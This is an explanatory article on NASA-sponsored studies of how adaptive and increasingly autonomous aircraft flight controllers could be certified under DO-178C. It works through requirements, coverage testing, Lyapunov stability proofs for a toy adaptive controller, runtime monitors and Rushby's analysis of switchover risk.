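# NASA-Sponsored Studies on Certifying Adaptive and Increasingly Autonomous Aircraft Systems

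## How aircraft software is approved, and why adaptive software does not fit

An airliner may not carry passengers until an aviation authority has certified its design, meaning it has accepted evidence that the design meets safety regulations. In the United States, that authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA approves software only as part of a particular aircraft or piece of equipment, once the maker has shown how its engineers specified, wrote and tested the software.

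During the 2010s NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia paid avionics companies, which make aircraft electronics, to study two kinds of software that fit this process poorly. An adaptive system uses feedback to change its behaviour during operation when the system or its environment changes. The usual example is a flight controller that retunes itself after a wing is damaged. An increasingly autonomous (IA) system takes over some of a human crew's tasks and decisions but is not fully autonomous. The companies delivered three studies, in 2013, 2015 and 2018, on whether the existing rules could cover such software and, if not, what would have to change.

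### From regulation to software

For large aeroplanes, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the required safety levels in qualitative terms and calls for a safety assessment, but it gives little detail on how to meet those levels. Industry documents provide the methods, and *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) explains how these documents connect.

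System engineers follow ARP4754A, guidelines that the engineering society SAE published in 2010. (A revision, ARP4754B, has since followed, according to the engineering-software company Ansys.) The engineers decide what functions the aircraft needs, turn those into requirements, and assign each requirement to hardware or software. Meanwhile, safety engineers use a companion document, ARP4761, to work out what happens when each function fails and how likely the failure is. They use the results to give each hardware or software item an assurance level from A to E, which determines how much evidence the item needs. Software developers then work from the requirements and the assurance level under DO-178C, the standard manufacturers normally use to show that airborne software is acceptable.

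The core of the guidance in DO-178C dates from 1992, when nobody was proposing to put a learning flight controller in an airliner. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) traces the series from a first edition in 1982 to a complete rewrite, DO-178B, in 1992. RTCA, the American association that publishes the series, and its European counterpart EUROCAE finished DO-178C in November 2011, under instructions to keep it compatible with DO-178B where possible. Regulators recognised the new edition in 2013.

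FAA advisory circulars describe the guidance as one acceptable way of meeting the regulations. A company may propose another, but this freedom is limited in practice. Jacklin (2008), in *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software*, observed that people generally treated DO-178B as a set of requirements because nobody had defined the alternatives.

### One requirement, from cockpit to code

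Suppose the system engineers decide that a horn must sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet and slower than 160 knots while any leg of the landing gear is not locked down. The safety engineers judge that it would be a "major" failure if the horn failed to sound when required, which makes the software Level C.

The developers first write a high-level requirement, which describes what the software must do at its boundary with the rest of the system. In this example, it must switch the horn on within 200 milliseconds of all three conditions becoming true. They then refine this into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from directly. This distinction follows the definitions in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. The low-level requirements here might be to read the sensors every 50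 milliseconds, compare the altitude with 500 and the speed with 160, and switch the horn on after three readings in a row that meet all the conditions. The programmer turns these into a few lines of code. At every step the team records links in both directions, so that an inspector can trace a line of code back to its requirement, or a requirement to its tests.

The tests also come from the requirements. A tester sets the altitude to 499 feet, the speed to 150 knots and one leg to unlocked, and expects the horn to sound there but not at 501 feet. Other tests feed in illegal values, such as a negative altitude, to check that the program handles them properly.

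The next step is to measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code's structure these tests have exercised. Suppose the programmer added a branch for a broken altimeter and no test ever ran it. Either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch should not be there. Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes the normal remedy as adding tests based on requirements until they exercise the whole structure. A program can reach full coverage and still compute the wrong thing, because coverage is only a check on the testing.

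The measure gets stricter as the assurance level rises. At Level C the tests must run every statement. Level B adds every outcome of every decision. At Level A the tests must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the result by itself. The horn's three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough (one with all three true, then one for each condition made false while the other two stay true). The reduction in tests grows quickly as conditions are added. In an example from LDRA, which sells testing tools, seven tests are enough for six conditions with 64 combinations.

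### Levels, objectives and supplements

DO-178C consists mainly of numbered objectives that an applicant must show have been met. The counts below come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. "With independence" means that someone other than the developer of an item must verify it.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: may prevent safe flight and landing | 71 | 33 |
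| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The number of objectives increases most from Level D to Level C, which adds checks of the low-level requirements and the design. Level A has only nine more objectives than Level C, but four times as many must be satisfied with independence. Holloway and Graydon found that the differences between Levels B and A all concern confidence in the evidence, and that Level A requires no new property of the software itself. A flight controller, the most popular candidate for adaptive software, would normally be Level A.

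DO-178C came with three supplements and a document on tools. The supplements adapt the core text to particular technologies, and an applicant cannot use one without the core, according to AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite*. DO-331 covers model-based development, in which engineers may express requirements or design as an executable model and may use simulation of that model as part of their evidence. DO-332 sets out the extra checks for object-oriented code, in which parts of a program inherit behaviour from other parts. DO-333 lets an applicant offer mathematical analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The tools document, DO-330, sets out what a developer must show about a software tool before relying on its output unchecked. DO-331 and DO-333 are the most relevant to adaptive software because they move some of the burden from testing to analysis. Wilkinson and colleagues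 consider this the main reason DO-178C might work for adaptive software when DO-178B could not.

### The assumption, and how adaptation breaks it

Holloway and Graydon spent several years writing out the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They found that the argument's conclusion is about safety, but its premises are all about correctness, meaning whether the program meets its requirements. The conclusion follows only because a separate safety process has already supplied the right requirements. If 500 feet leaves the pilot too little time to react, horn software that meets its requirements will still give its warning too late.

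Approval therefore depends on someone being able to write down the right behaviour in advance. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the assumption that correct behaviour can be "specified, predicted, and verified" before operation. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) use the slightly stronger phrase "completely specified".

Now take a very simple controller that moves the elevator, the tail surface that pitches the nose up or down. It multiplies the pitch error by a fixed number, the gain:

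command = k × error

With k = 2 and an error of 3 degrees, the command should be 6 degrees. A tester can write that number down beforehand, run the program and compare. An adaptive controller has the same line of code, but after each cycle it also adjusts the gain by an amount that depends on the error it has just seen:

new k = old k + f(error)

After an hour of rough air, k might be 1.7 or 2.4, so the right answer to the same test might be 5.1 or 7.2 degrees. The tester cannot tell which without knowing everything that happened during that hour. Limiting k to between 1 and 3 helps by ruling out extreme values, but infinitely many remain, and the aircraft has to be controllable at all of them. Real controllers adjust many such parameters at once. All the values these parameters could take make up the learned state space, and Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that no review, test or conventional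 analysis can show that the requirements hold throughout it.

Structural coverage does not help here, because it measures only how much of the code the tests have run. One test that runs the line "command = k × error" covers that statement completely, whatever the value of k, but the software's behaviour now depends on that value, which is not in the code.

Gain scheduling, which many aircraft already use, does not have this problem. Engineers work out sets of gains for a finite number of flight conditions, and the computer picks the stored set that fits the current speed and altitude. At each condition the controller is fixed, so ordinary testing works. A neural network that engineers train on the ground and then freeze also avoids the problem, because its parameters stay constant in flight. Frozen networks raise other difficulties, but the FAA has since accepted one.

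### Jacklin's gaps

Five years before the first of the three studies, Jacklin, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, condensed DO-178B into 25 topics and assessed whether each was harder for an adaptive flight controller than for a conventional one. He found that 19 were no harder, including configuration management, coding standards and problem reports. The six harder topics were performance requirements, software requirements, the verification plan, test cases, life cycle data and the overall plan for certification.

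That list is short, and some developers at the time argued that existing methods could satisfy every item on it. Jacklin partly agreed, since a company can certainly write a document with "requirements" at the top, but DO-178B contains no measure of whether such a document is good enough. FAA officials and the designated engineers who work with them make that judgement, and they have little basis for it without an approved adaptive controller to compare against. Rushby (2009) argued similarly in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems* that certification by standards works well in conservative fields, where experience accumulates, and seems likely to work less well where innovation outpaces experience. This lack of experience seems the more serious objection, because better paperwork would not remove it.

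Adaptive controllers also pose technical problems. Engineers judge a conventional controller by its stability margins, which measure how far it is from losing control, but those margins assume that the controller doesn't change. Learning can also go wrong when the controller is performing well. Once the errors become tiny, the learning algorithm's input is mostly measurement noise, and it may start adjusting the gains to fit the noise and diverge. Engineers can inject small disturbances to give the algorithm more than noise to learn from, though this makes flight less steady, or they can switch the learning off when the error is low. Either fix is hard to verify by analysis.

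Simulation is limited by the number of runs it requires. The usual practice is to pick test values for each parameter and run the combinations. Three parameters with five values each require 125 runs (Jacklin prints 243, apparently having swapped the base and the exponent). Ten parameters require nearly ten million runs, even with only five values each.

Mathematics offers a way round the counting. In a Lyapunov proof, named after the Russian mathematician, an engineer looks for a quantity V that is positive whenever the aircraft is away from the state it should settle in, and that never increases as time passes:

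V(x) > 0 and dV/dt ≤ 0

Here x is the state of the aircraft. V decreases like the energy of a swinging pendulum as it slows, and if such a V exists, the aircraft stays near the desired state after a disturbance. Jacklin objected to relying on this proof because it needs an accurate model of the aircraft, and damage changes the aircraft. The proof also doesn't guarantee how fast the controller learns, so a damaged aircraft could crash before the controller has learned to fly it. He suspected that such proofs would never satisfy certification officials, few of whom could follow them, and put more hope in high-fidelity simulation. Honeywell's team later relied much more on proof.

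### Formal methods and runtime assurance

Formal methods establish a stated property of a model or program by mathematical proof or exhaustive automated analysis, whereas testing checks only a sample of cases. A proof can cover infinitely many values at once, such as every value of k between 1 and 3. In model checking, engineers describe the system as a finite set of states, and a tool checks whether any state the system can reach violates a safety property. Because a model checker works on discrete states, engineers must round continuous quantities like airspeed quite coarsely, and Jacklin warned that rounding too coarsely will probably hide important states. The results of any formal method apply to the real aircraft only to the extent that the model matches it.

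Runtime assurance is a way to use a component that engineers may never fully verify. A trusted monitor watches the component in flight and switches to a safe fallback when some limit is reached. Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* describes one version, the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha devised. An untrusted controller flies the aircraft inside an envelope, a monitor uses a Lyapunov function as the limit, and a certified controller takes over when the aircraft reaches it. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the fallback and the switch between controllers, all of which can be conventional software. But the fallback was designed for a healthy aircraft, and damage is the main reason for wanting an adaptive controller. After damage, Rushby noted, the limit has to be removed, and the problem of certifying the switchover returns.

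*Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) summarises a NASA workshop held in January 2016. A recurring theme was that engineers should verify that an autonomous system avoids prohibited behaviour, because nobody can foresee everything it will do.

### Why NASA and the FAA wanted the studies

The FAA was interested for practical reasons. Adaptive control had flown for decades on military and research aircraft but not on commercial ones, and planners expected adaptive software in the Next Generation Air Transportation System, the programme to modernise American air traffic control. Under an agreement between the FAA and NASA, researchers at NASA Langley first surveyed machine learning and adaptive control. Honeywell then took over the work. It was told to use DO-178B and DO-178C as far as possible, recommend alternatives where they failed,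 and produce a basis for FAA policy, guidance and training.

The clearest statement of NASA's broader interest came from a committee of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science. At NASA's request, the committee spent about 18 months on a research agenda and published *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* in the summer of 2014. It used "increasingly autonomous" for everything between today's autopilots and aircraft that need no pilot. Lauber (2015), the committee's co-chair, presented the results to Congress in *Testimony of John K. Lauber*. The committee had found 14 barriers, including inadequate verification methods and a certification process that took too little account of these systems' special characteristics. It proposed eight research projects and called four of them the most urgent and difficult: the behaviour of adaptive systems, operation without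 continuous human oversight, modelling and simulation, and verification and certification. Lauber also mentioned an "electronic co-pilot" for aircraft with a single pilot, which is close to the subject of the last of NASA's three studies.

The earliest of these studies, *Regulatory considerations for adaptive systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and Bharadwaj, 2013), presented Honeywell's findings a year before the Council's report, so the report cannot have prompted it. The FAA published its own edition of that study in 2016, adding the survey by Langley's researchers. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, at the avionics maker Rockwell Collins and the research company SIFT, widened the subject from adaptive control to artificial intelligence. A Honeywell team and Rushby, of the research institute SRI International, wrote *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt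 and colleagues, 2018).

| Contractor | Sponsor | Date | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeywell | NASA Langley, with the FAA | June 2013; FAA edition April 2016 | Can an adaptive flight controller satisfy DO-178B and DO-178C, and what else would it need? |
| Rockwell Collins and SIFT | NASA Langley | March 2015 | Which adaptive and AI algorithms might aircraft use, and what stands in the way of certifying each? |
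| Honeywell and SRI International | NASA | May 2018 | What must change in requirements, safety assurance, architecture and verification when an automated system takes over part of a pilot's role? |

In their 2018 study, Alves and colleagues point out that current approval practice also relies on a human pilot to take over after many automation failures. That safeguard is much weaker when the automation replaces one of the pilots, even if the software never learns in flight.

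None of the three is a rule. A NASA contractor report presents the findings of the people NASA paid, and the FAA's edition of Honeywell's study carries a notice that it "does not constitute FAA policy". A manufacturer that followed all of Honeywell's recommendations would still have to persuade the FAA that they were sufficient.

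## Honeywell's example: an adaptive flight controller designed to be assured

The study began with a survey by NASA Langley's researchers that drew on about 200 publications. They first tried to define their terms, and dropped "deterministic" because every physical system has some randomness. Wilkinson and colleagues later noted that the controller Honeywell chose is deterministic if you know its starting conditions, including everything it has learned so far.

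The Langley researchers describe adaptation as a loop of four steps: collect data, analyse it, decide, and act. A conventional controller decides by picking a response that engineers worked out in advance, while an adaptive controller changes its own parameters and repeats the loop to check whether the change helped. By this definition, gain scheduling isn't adaptive, although Jacklin had counted it as a partial form of adaptive control.

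### Choosing one controller

Honeywell's team began the second phase by condensing the survey into a taxonomy. Its main branches are below, along with where the controller the team later studied fits among them.

| Question | Main options | Honeywell's example |
|---|---|---|
| What adapts, and for what purpose? | Control, monitoring or planning; a change in parameters or in structure | Flight control, by changing parameters |
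| When and where? | Continuously or on a trigger; on board or elsewhere | On board; it monitors continuously but uses new values only after a trigger |
| How? | Supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement learning; bounded or unbounded | Supervised and bounded |

In supervised learning, the system compares its output with a target. In unsupervised learning, it looks for patterns without a target, and in reinforcement learning, it tries out actions to maximise a reward.

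The team decided that it was infeasible to judge adaptive systems in general, because the evidence needed depends heavily on where a system falls in this table. Software that searches recorded flight data for signs of wear can make a mistake without immediate harm, since an engineer can check the result before anyone acts on it. When a controller retunes itself in flight, nobody can check the changes before they take effect. So the team picked one type of system and asked what approving it would require.

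Honeywell chose flight control partly because adaptive controllers had already flown on an F-111 with a shape-changing wing, on guided bombs, and on a small unmanned F/A-18 that landed with a damaged wing. It had also tentatively concluded that a safe adaptive system would need built-in limits, and that engineers would have to be able to model the system accurately enough for automated analysis, which was the other reason for the choice.

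That ruled out two kinds of learning. Genetic algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, alter them at random and select the fittest. Self-modifying programs, which the study calls reflective, change their own code or structure as they run. The team thought both would be extremely hard to model. (The Langley researchers had already judged a genetic algorithm very unlikely to be proposed for a civil aircraft, because a random search can't guarantee a result.)

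The team excluded gain scheduling for the opposite reason, because ordinary DO-178C methods can already verify a few predetermined settings. It also left out networks that engineers train and freeze before flight. The survey's example was a fuel gauge by Goodrich and Barron Associates, in which a small network replaced a very large lookup table. After training, the engineers fixed the network and showed mathematically that its output stayed within bounds between the points they had tested. Using it then raised much the same concerns as using conventional software.

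The remaining design was still too difficult for the normal approach to testing, but it was also the type of adaptive system most likely to be analyzable. That made it a sensible place to start, though we would learn little from success here about a network that adds neurons to itself in flight, for example.

### How the controller works

The controller contains a reference model, which computes how the aircraft should respond to each command. During flight, the controller compares the aircraft's actual response with the model's and calculates new parameter values that would bring the two closer together. It stays in a fixed configuration until a trigger arrives, then switches to the new values. The trigger could be a command from the pilot, a failure, or a signal from the vehicle health management system, which monitors the sensors, hydraulics, actuators and control surfaces.

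If a monitor later detects a problem, a recovery behaviour has to take over. Wilkinson and colleagues leave the details to the requirements for each aircraft, but the obvious candidate is the conventional controller that was in control before the trigger.

Adaptive controllers commonly calculate new gains in one of two ways. A direct controller adjusts its gains according to the error. An indirect controller first estimates how the aircraft now behaves, then calculates the gains from that estimate. Honeywell's diagram has a box for system identification, which is the indirect arrangement, though the team meant the design to be a generalisation of several real controllers.

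The team set two safety requirements before looking at any software standard:

- The parameters must stay inside predetermined ranges that guarantee stability and controllability.
- The control error must converge to approximately zero, within an arbitrarily small bound, in finite time. (The FAA edition prints "infinite time", almost certainly a typing slip, since a promise to recover eventually is not much use to a falling aircraft.)

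### A small proof

A toy controller shows how far a mathematical proof can go towards meeting these requirements. It is direct, because that makes the algebra shorter.

Let x be the aircraft's pitch rate in degrees per second, r the pitch rate the pilot asks for, and u the effect of the elevator. A prime means a rate of change. The aircraft, the reference model and the controller are:

x' = ax + u

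xm' = −2xm + 2r

u = −kx + 2r

The number a describes the aircraft, and the controller doesn't have its value. If a is positive, any pitch rate grows unless the elevator opposes it. The model's pitch rate xm instead settles at r, closing about 63% of the gap between them in half a second.

Substituting the controller into the first equation gives x' = (a − k)x + 2r. This matches the model exactly if k = a + 2, so call that ideal gain k*. The controller can't calculate k* without knowing a. It can measure the error e = x − xm, and it adjusts k by the rule

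k' = g·e·x

where g is a positive number that sets the speed of learning.

To prove that this works, we need a Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity from the previous section. Take one that combines the error in the aircraft's motion with the error in the gain:

V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

From the equations above, e' = −2e − (k − k*)x. If a is constant then so is k*, and

V' = e·e' + (k − k*)·k'/g

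V' = −2e² − (k − k*)·e·x + (k − k*)·e·x

V' = −2e²

The learning rule is designed to make the last two terms cancel. V can therefore never increase, so e and k both stay bounded. V also can't fall below zero, so the total of 2e² over all future time is at most V's starting value. As long as the pilot's commands stay bounded, e's rate of change is bounded too, so e must approach zero.

Before the aircraft is damaged, a = 1 and the controller has learned the ideal gain, k = 3. The damage suddenly raises a to 3 and the ideal gain to 5. With k still at 3, the aircraft follows x' = 2r. If the pilot was holding a steady 1 degree per second, the pitch rate starts climbing by 2 degrees per second every second.

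At that moment e = 0 and k is 2 away from its ideal value, so V = 2/g. Since V can't rise above this, k must stay between 3 and 7 from then on, and the error can't exceed 2/√g, which is 2 degrees per second if g = 1. We derived these limits without running any simulations, and they hold for every bounded command from the pilot.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof doesn't show that k ever reaches 5. It does in the case above because the pilot's steady command keeps the aircraft moving, which gives the controller something to learn from. Suppose instead that the pilot is commanding zero pitch rate when the damage happens, and then a gust knocks x to 1. Solving the equations exactly with g = 1 shows that the pitch rate fades to zero and k stops at 4. The error vanishes, as the proof guarantees, but the gain is still wrong. The next time the pilot asks for 1 degree per second, the aircraft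 will head toward 2 until the controller adapts further.

It doesn't establish how long recovery takes, either. Near the end of the steady-command case, the remaining error shrinks over about 20 seconds if g = 0.1 and about one second if g = 1. Raising g to 10 adds an oscillation with a period of roughly two seconds and doesn't make the error settle any faster. Nguyen (2018) wrote in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* that no analytical or formal method existed for verifying that the parameters converge to the correct solution within a given time.

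The algebra assumes that a stays constant after the damage, which would not be true if a loose panel were flapping in the wind. It also assumes that the elevator still has its full effect and unlimited travel. If u is limited to 6 in either direction and a = 3, no gain can stop a pitch rate above 2. Finally, the algebra assumes perfect measurements and no delay.

When the pilot commands nothing, sensor noise steadily raises the gain k. In that case xm is zero, so the error is the measured pitch rate x and the learning rule becomes k' = g·x², which can't be negative. If the measurement noise is about 0.1 degrees per second and g = 1, k rises by 36 in an hour, say from 5 to 41. This increase is harmful only because real computers and actuators have delays. The delay the damaged aircraft could tolerate before becoming unstable falls from about 0.23 seconds at k = 5 to about 0.04 seconds at k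 = 41.

Nguyen, who led a control group at NASA Ames, called adaptive control "inherently non-robust" for reasons like these, and added that Lyapunov theory can't predict how close a system is to instability. He and Rushby both cite the crash of an X-15 research aircraft, which killed its pilot.

### Five objectives and their monitors

To supplement a proof, Honeywell's team wrote five system safety objectives, most of which address ways a proof like this can stop applying in flight. The right-hand column relates each objective to the toy controller.

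| Safety objective | Proposed safeguards | The matching weakness in the toy controller |
|---|---|---|
| Ensure stability and convergence during development | Proofs; explicit assumptions and limits, including a maximum convergence time; requirements for recovery after an alarm | The proof gives no deadline and depends on its assumptions |
| Ensure both still hold in flight | Limits on inputs and learned values; monitors for stability, convergence and computing load; tools that measure confidence in a network's learning and predict unstable regions | Delay, limited elevator travel or a changing a can invalidate the proof |
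| Let the adaptive part control only when appropriate | Health monitoring, plus the same confidence and prediction tools, to engage and disengage it | Something has to recognise that a has changed |
| Avoid harmful jolts when it engages or disengages | A fader that blends the two controllers; learning before the trigger | At x = 2, a jump in k from 3 to 5 changes the elevator command by 4 at once |
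| Stop it learning from noise or drifting from a good solution | A dead band that ignores small signals; updates only when the aircraft is moving enough | With no command, noise can only raise k |

I would not read this table as five finished solutions. For example, the limits on learned values correspond to the team's own requirement for bounded parameters. If engineers had capped k at 4, the damaged aircraft would be stable, but k would stay at the cap and the aircraft would pitch at twice the rate the pilot asked for. Nguyen describes this as a fundamental trade-off, in which bounds make the controller more robust but worse at following commands. To choose a good bound, engineers have to know roughly how bad the damage could be.

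Learning before the trigger also has a drawback. While the conventional controller is flying, changing k in the background doesn't affect the aircraft, so the toy controller would keep adjusting k with no feedback on whether the change helped. An indirect design works much better. If x = 1, u = −3 and the pitch rate is steady, then a must be 3, whichever controller is flying. This is a good reason for Honeywell's diagram to include system identification.

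The fallback is still the biggest gap. In the toy example, returning to the original gain of 3 after the damage brings back the drift that made adaptation necessary, and would make the aircraft unstable if a had risen to 4. The Langley researchers had warned that a direct adaptive controller might have no usable backup, so its approval would rest entirely on the analysis done before flight.

### Can anyone certify the switch?

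Rushby had a more basic objection to designs that, like Honeywell's, depend on switching from a conventional controller to an adaptive one after damage. Automatic switchover, he wrote, "is impossible to certify in my view", and pilots would never use a manual switch.

Rushby worries mostly about switching when nothing is wrong. He uses American Airlines Flight 903 to show how a recovery mechanism can endanger a flight. In 1997, its pilots were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a violent upset when the aircraft's fault detection reset their flight displays. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second, and the designers had assumed that such a reading must be an error.

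He also put the worry into a formula. Slightly simplified, the risk in an aircraft with a monitored switch is at most

f × c1 × M + (1 − f) × c2 × P

Here f is the fraction of flights that need the adaptive mode. M is the probability that the aircraft fails to adapt when it should, and c1 is the harm done if that happens. P is the probability that the monitor has a flaw that could trigger the switch wrongly, and c2 is the harm done if the aircraft adapts when it shouldn't.

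Suppose one flight in ten million needs the adaptive mode, and that both mistakes are equally harmful. Without an adaptive mode, the risk is f × c1. Even if the adaptive mode always worked when needed, adding it would reduce the risk only if P were below about one in ten million. The threshold is this low because a false alarm could happen on almost any flight, while very few flights need the adaptive mode. Rushby concluded that P "must be very small indeed".

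The best reply starts from Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*. A safety argument for the conventional controller has to list the assumptions under which that controller is safe, so a monitor could check those assumptions and switch to the adaptive mode only when one of them fails. Rushby calls this a "potentially certifiable" way into an adaptive mode. The monitor can also be much simpler than the system it monitors. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) argue that engineers can plausibly claim that a very simple, thoroughly analysed component is free of critical faults, and can assign a probability to that claim being wrong.

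Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, uses an Airbus A340 incident to explain why a monitor should check assumptions rather than whether the software meets its requirements. In 2005, the aircraft lost two engines over Europe with plenty of fuel on board. The computer in charge of the fuel pumps was sending correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. The root of the problem was faulty requirements, so a monitor that compared the software with its detailed requirements would have found nothing wrong.

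A monitor can't check every assumption. In the same year, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly because its software assumed that at most one accelerometer would be faulty, and two were. *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?* (Rushby, 2008) gives this as an example of an assumption that is not readily sensed. Damage also seems hard to sense. In the toy example, a strong gust and a change in *a* can both produce a large error, and the monitor has to tell them apart quickly. If a health management system has to monitor much of the aircraft to do this, it is no longer a very simple component.

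I find another reply stronger, which is to make false alarms less harmful. Suppose the switch fires by mistake on the healthy aircraft and sets k to 5. The aircraft then follows x' = −4x + 2r and settles at half the pitch rate the pilot asked for. That's unpleasant, but the aircraft is stable, as it is for every other value of k from 3 to 7. If a false switch does a thousandth of the harm of a missed one, the monitor can be a thousand times less reliable, and the figure of one in ten million becomes one in ten thousand.

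Honeywell's bounded parameters could achieve this, provided that engineers prove the healthy aircraft is safe at every value in the range. Rushby suggested much the same for controllers that adapt all the time. Engineers would prove that the aircraft is safe whatever the controller has learned, so that learning affects only performance.

However, the same range also has to suit the damaged aircraft, so Rushby's objection applies again. He thought it almost impossible to state useful assumptions about damage, because any part of any surface might come off cleanly or be left flapping. With k limited to 7, the toy controller can't save an aircraft whose a has jumped to 8. So I think Honeywell's design overcomes the objection for modest, foreseeable changes, but not for the badly damaged aircraft that people usually mention when they argue for adaptive control.

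Rushby himself preferred to use adaptation to improve trim and reduce the number of gain schedules. An aircraft may have as many as 30, and each needs certification. The Simplex architecture suits this use, with a crude but safe conventional controller as the fallback. The system doesn't have to detect damage, and the fallback still works.

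## Honeywell's comparison of the controller with DO-178C, objective by objective

After Honeywell's team had chosen its controller and written the five safety objectives, it went through DO-178C to find the parts an applicant would struggle to satisfy. For each DO-178C objective, the team noted its purpose, why adaptation might make it harder to satisfy, and what evidence an applicant could offer instead. These notes became Appendix C of the FAA edition.

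### A different question

Jacklin and others had asked how an adaptive controller could comply with DO-178B, and what to change in DO-178B where the controller couldn't. Wilkinson and colleagues thought it was more useful to ask how engineers can write verifiable requirements for an adaptive system. DO-178C assumes that the requirements are correct and complete, so amending it won't help if they are wrong.

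In the toy controller of the previous section, a requirement that fixes the elevator command for a given pitch rate becomes useless once the gain k starts to change. A better requirement is that k stay between 3 and 7 and that the error never exceed 2 degrees per second. Engineers can prove this before flight, and a tester can check it in any run without knowing what the controller has learned. But the proof assumes that damage raises a, the number that describes the aircraft, from 1 to no more than 3, so it depends heavily on whether 3 is a sound limit.

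### What the comparison covers

The appendix covers 49 of DO-178C's 71 Level A objectives. The team often grouped several objectives in one entry, but the counts below include each objective separately.

| Part of DO-178C | Compared | Harder | No harder | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-2: developing requirements and code | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| A-3: checking high-level requirements | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
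| A-4: checking the design | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| A-5: checking the code | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| A-6: testing | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A-7: checking the tests | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 49 | 39 | 8 | 2 |

Four of the eight objectives in the "no harder" column concern conformance to standards, such as a company's coding rules. A reviewer can check those without caring what value k has. The others are:

- producing the executable program and loading it onto the target computer;
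- partitioning, which stops one program from interfering with another on the same computer;
- confirming that the output of software integration is complete and correct;
- confirming that test results are correct and explaining any discrepancies.

The team gave a flat "not more difficult" only to the executable program. It qualified the other seven with "possibly" or "might".

Of the 22 objectives missing from the appendix, one is about developing the software architecture and the rest cover planning, configuration management, quality assurance and liaison with the certification authority. The omission of planning matters because Jacklin had counted the verification and certification plans among his harder topics.

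### From requirements to code

The A-2 objectives are meant to ensure that developers turn system requirements into software requirements, and those into code, without losing anything or adding anything unintended. Adaptation makes this harder because stability and convergence are properties of the whole loop of aircraft and controller rather than of any single line of code, so developers can lose them in the process.

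The toy controller's proof, for example, treats k as changing continuously, but a flight computer works in steps. Suppose it runs every 50 milliseconds with g = 1, and the damage happens while the pilot is holding 1 degree per second. By the end of the first step the error has grown to about 0.11, but k is still 3, because the error was zero when the computer last read the sensors. V has therefore risen from 2 to about 2.006, although it can never rise under the proof's assumptions. The excess is tiny and shrinks quickly with a shorter step, but the theorem is still about a slightly different controller from the one in the aircraft. Honeywell recommended that engineers model a digital system in discrete time from the start, which avoids this particular mismatch.

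The team's other remedy was to use the system engineers' mathematical model directly as the software requirements, so that nobody has to translate it into prose and back. Developers would then use formal methods to check that each lower level keeps the properties of the one above. The appendix suggests five kinds of technique:

- model checking;
- compositional verification, which proves facts about the parts and combines them;
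- static analysis, which examines code without running it;
- program synthesis, which generates code from a specification;
- runtime analysis, which checks properties while the program runs.

The objectives in A-3 to A-5 are met mainly through human review of the requirements, design and code. A reviewer can read a line that updates k, confirm that it matches its requirement and follow the trace links in both directions. But these checks don't show how the aircraft will behave an hour later. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore rated compliance, accuracy, verifiability and traceability as harder, and proposed formal analysis to supplement the reviews.

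Compatibility with the target computer is a separate problem because the worst-case demand for memory and processing time may depend on what the system has learned. The toy controller always does the same few sums, but a routine that repeats until its estimate of the aircraft settles might need three passes in cruise and thirty after damage. Honeywell's answer was to set limits on computing load, add monitors that enforce them, and verify that the software implements both. This is much easier than proving how long the routine could ever take, but a limit could cut the routine off after damage, when the aircraft most needs the result.

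Ten of the appendix's entries repeat the list of five techniques in nearly the same words. The list only offers options, since the team did not work out which technique would establish which property of its controller, or how much effort that would take. The team also reported that the available tools could not show that compiled code conforms to its requirements or that the software meets its worst-case timing limits.

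### Why testing fails

The A-6 objectives require tests showing that the executable program meets its requirements with normal inputs and keeps working with abnormal ones. For an adaptive controller, the tests have to cover the learned values as well as the inputs.

Dividing the permitted range of each of a controller's eight learned gains into ten intervals gives 10⁸, or 100 million, combinations. At 20 seconds per test, running them one after another would take 63 years. A thousand simulators running in parallel would finish in 23 days, so testing every combination is plausible at this size. With twelve gains, the same simulators would need more than 600 years. These figures cover only one flight condition, one pilot command and one kind of damage.

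A finished grid also tests only one point in each range. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a smaller search with a full grid of trials that had already been run. The search used 631 trials, a little over half the grid, and found 181 of the 195 successful ones. It missed two small regions where the controller occasionally succeeded. One of the two coverage measures still gave a perfect score, because the search had tried every value of every variable at least once. The error was harmless because the missed regions contained successes, but in a flight controller that is safe almost everywhere, a similar search could miss a small unsafe region.

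Honeywell proposed using formal methods to choose the test cases and compute the expected results, along with Monte Carlo simulation, which avoids the grid by drawing test values at random. If a million independent runs produce no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million such runs would fail. But this applies only to the mix of values they drew from, and nobody knows in advance how often real flights would leave the gains in a given combination. The team concluded that the difficulty of testing is "insuperable unless guided by analysis".

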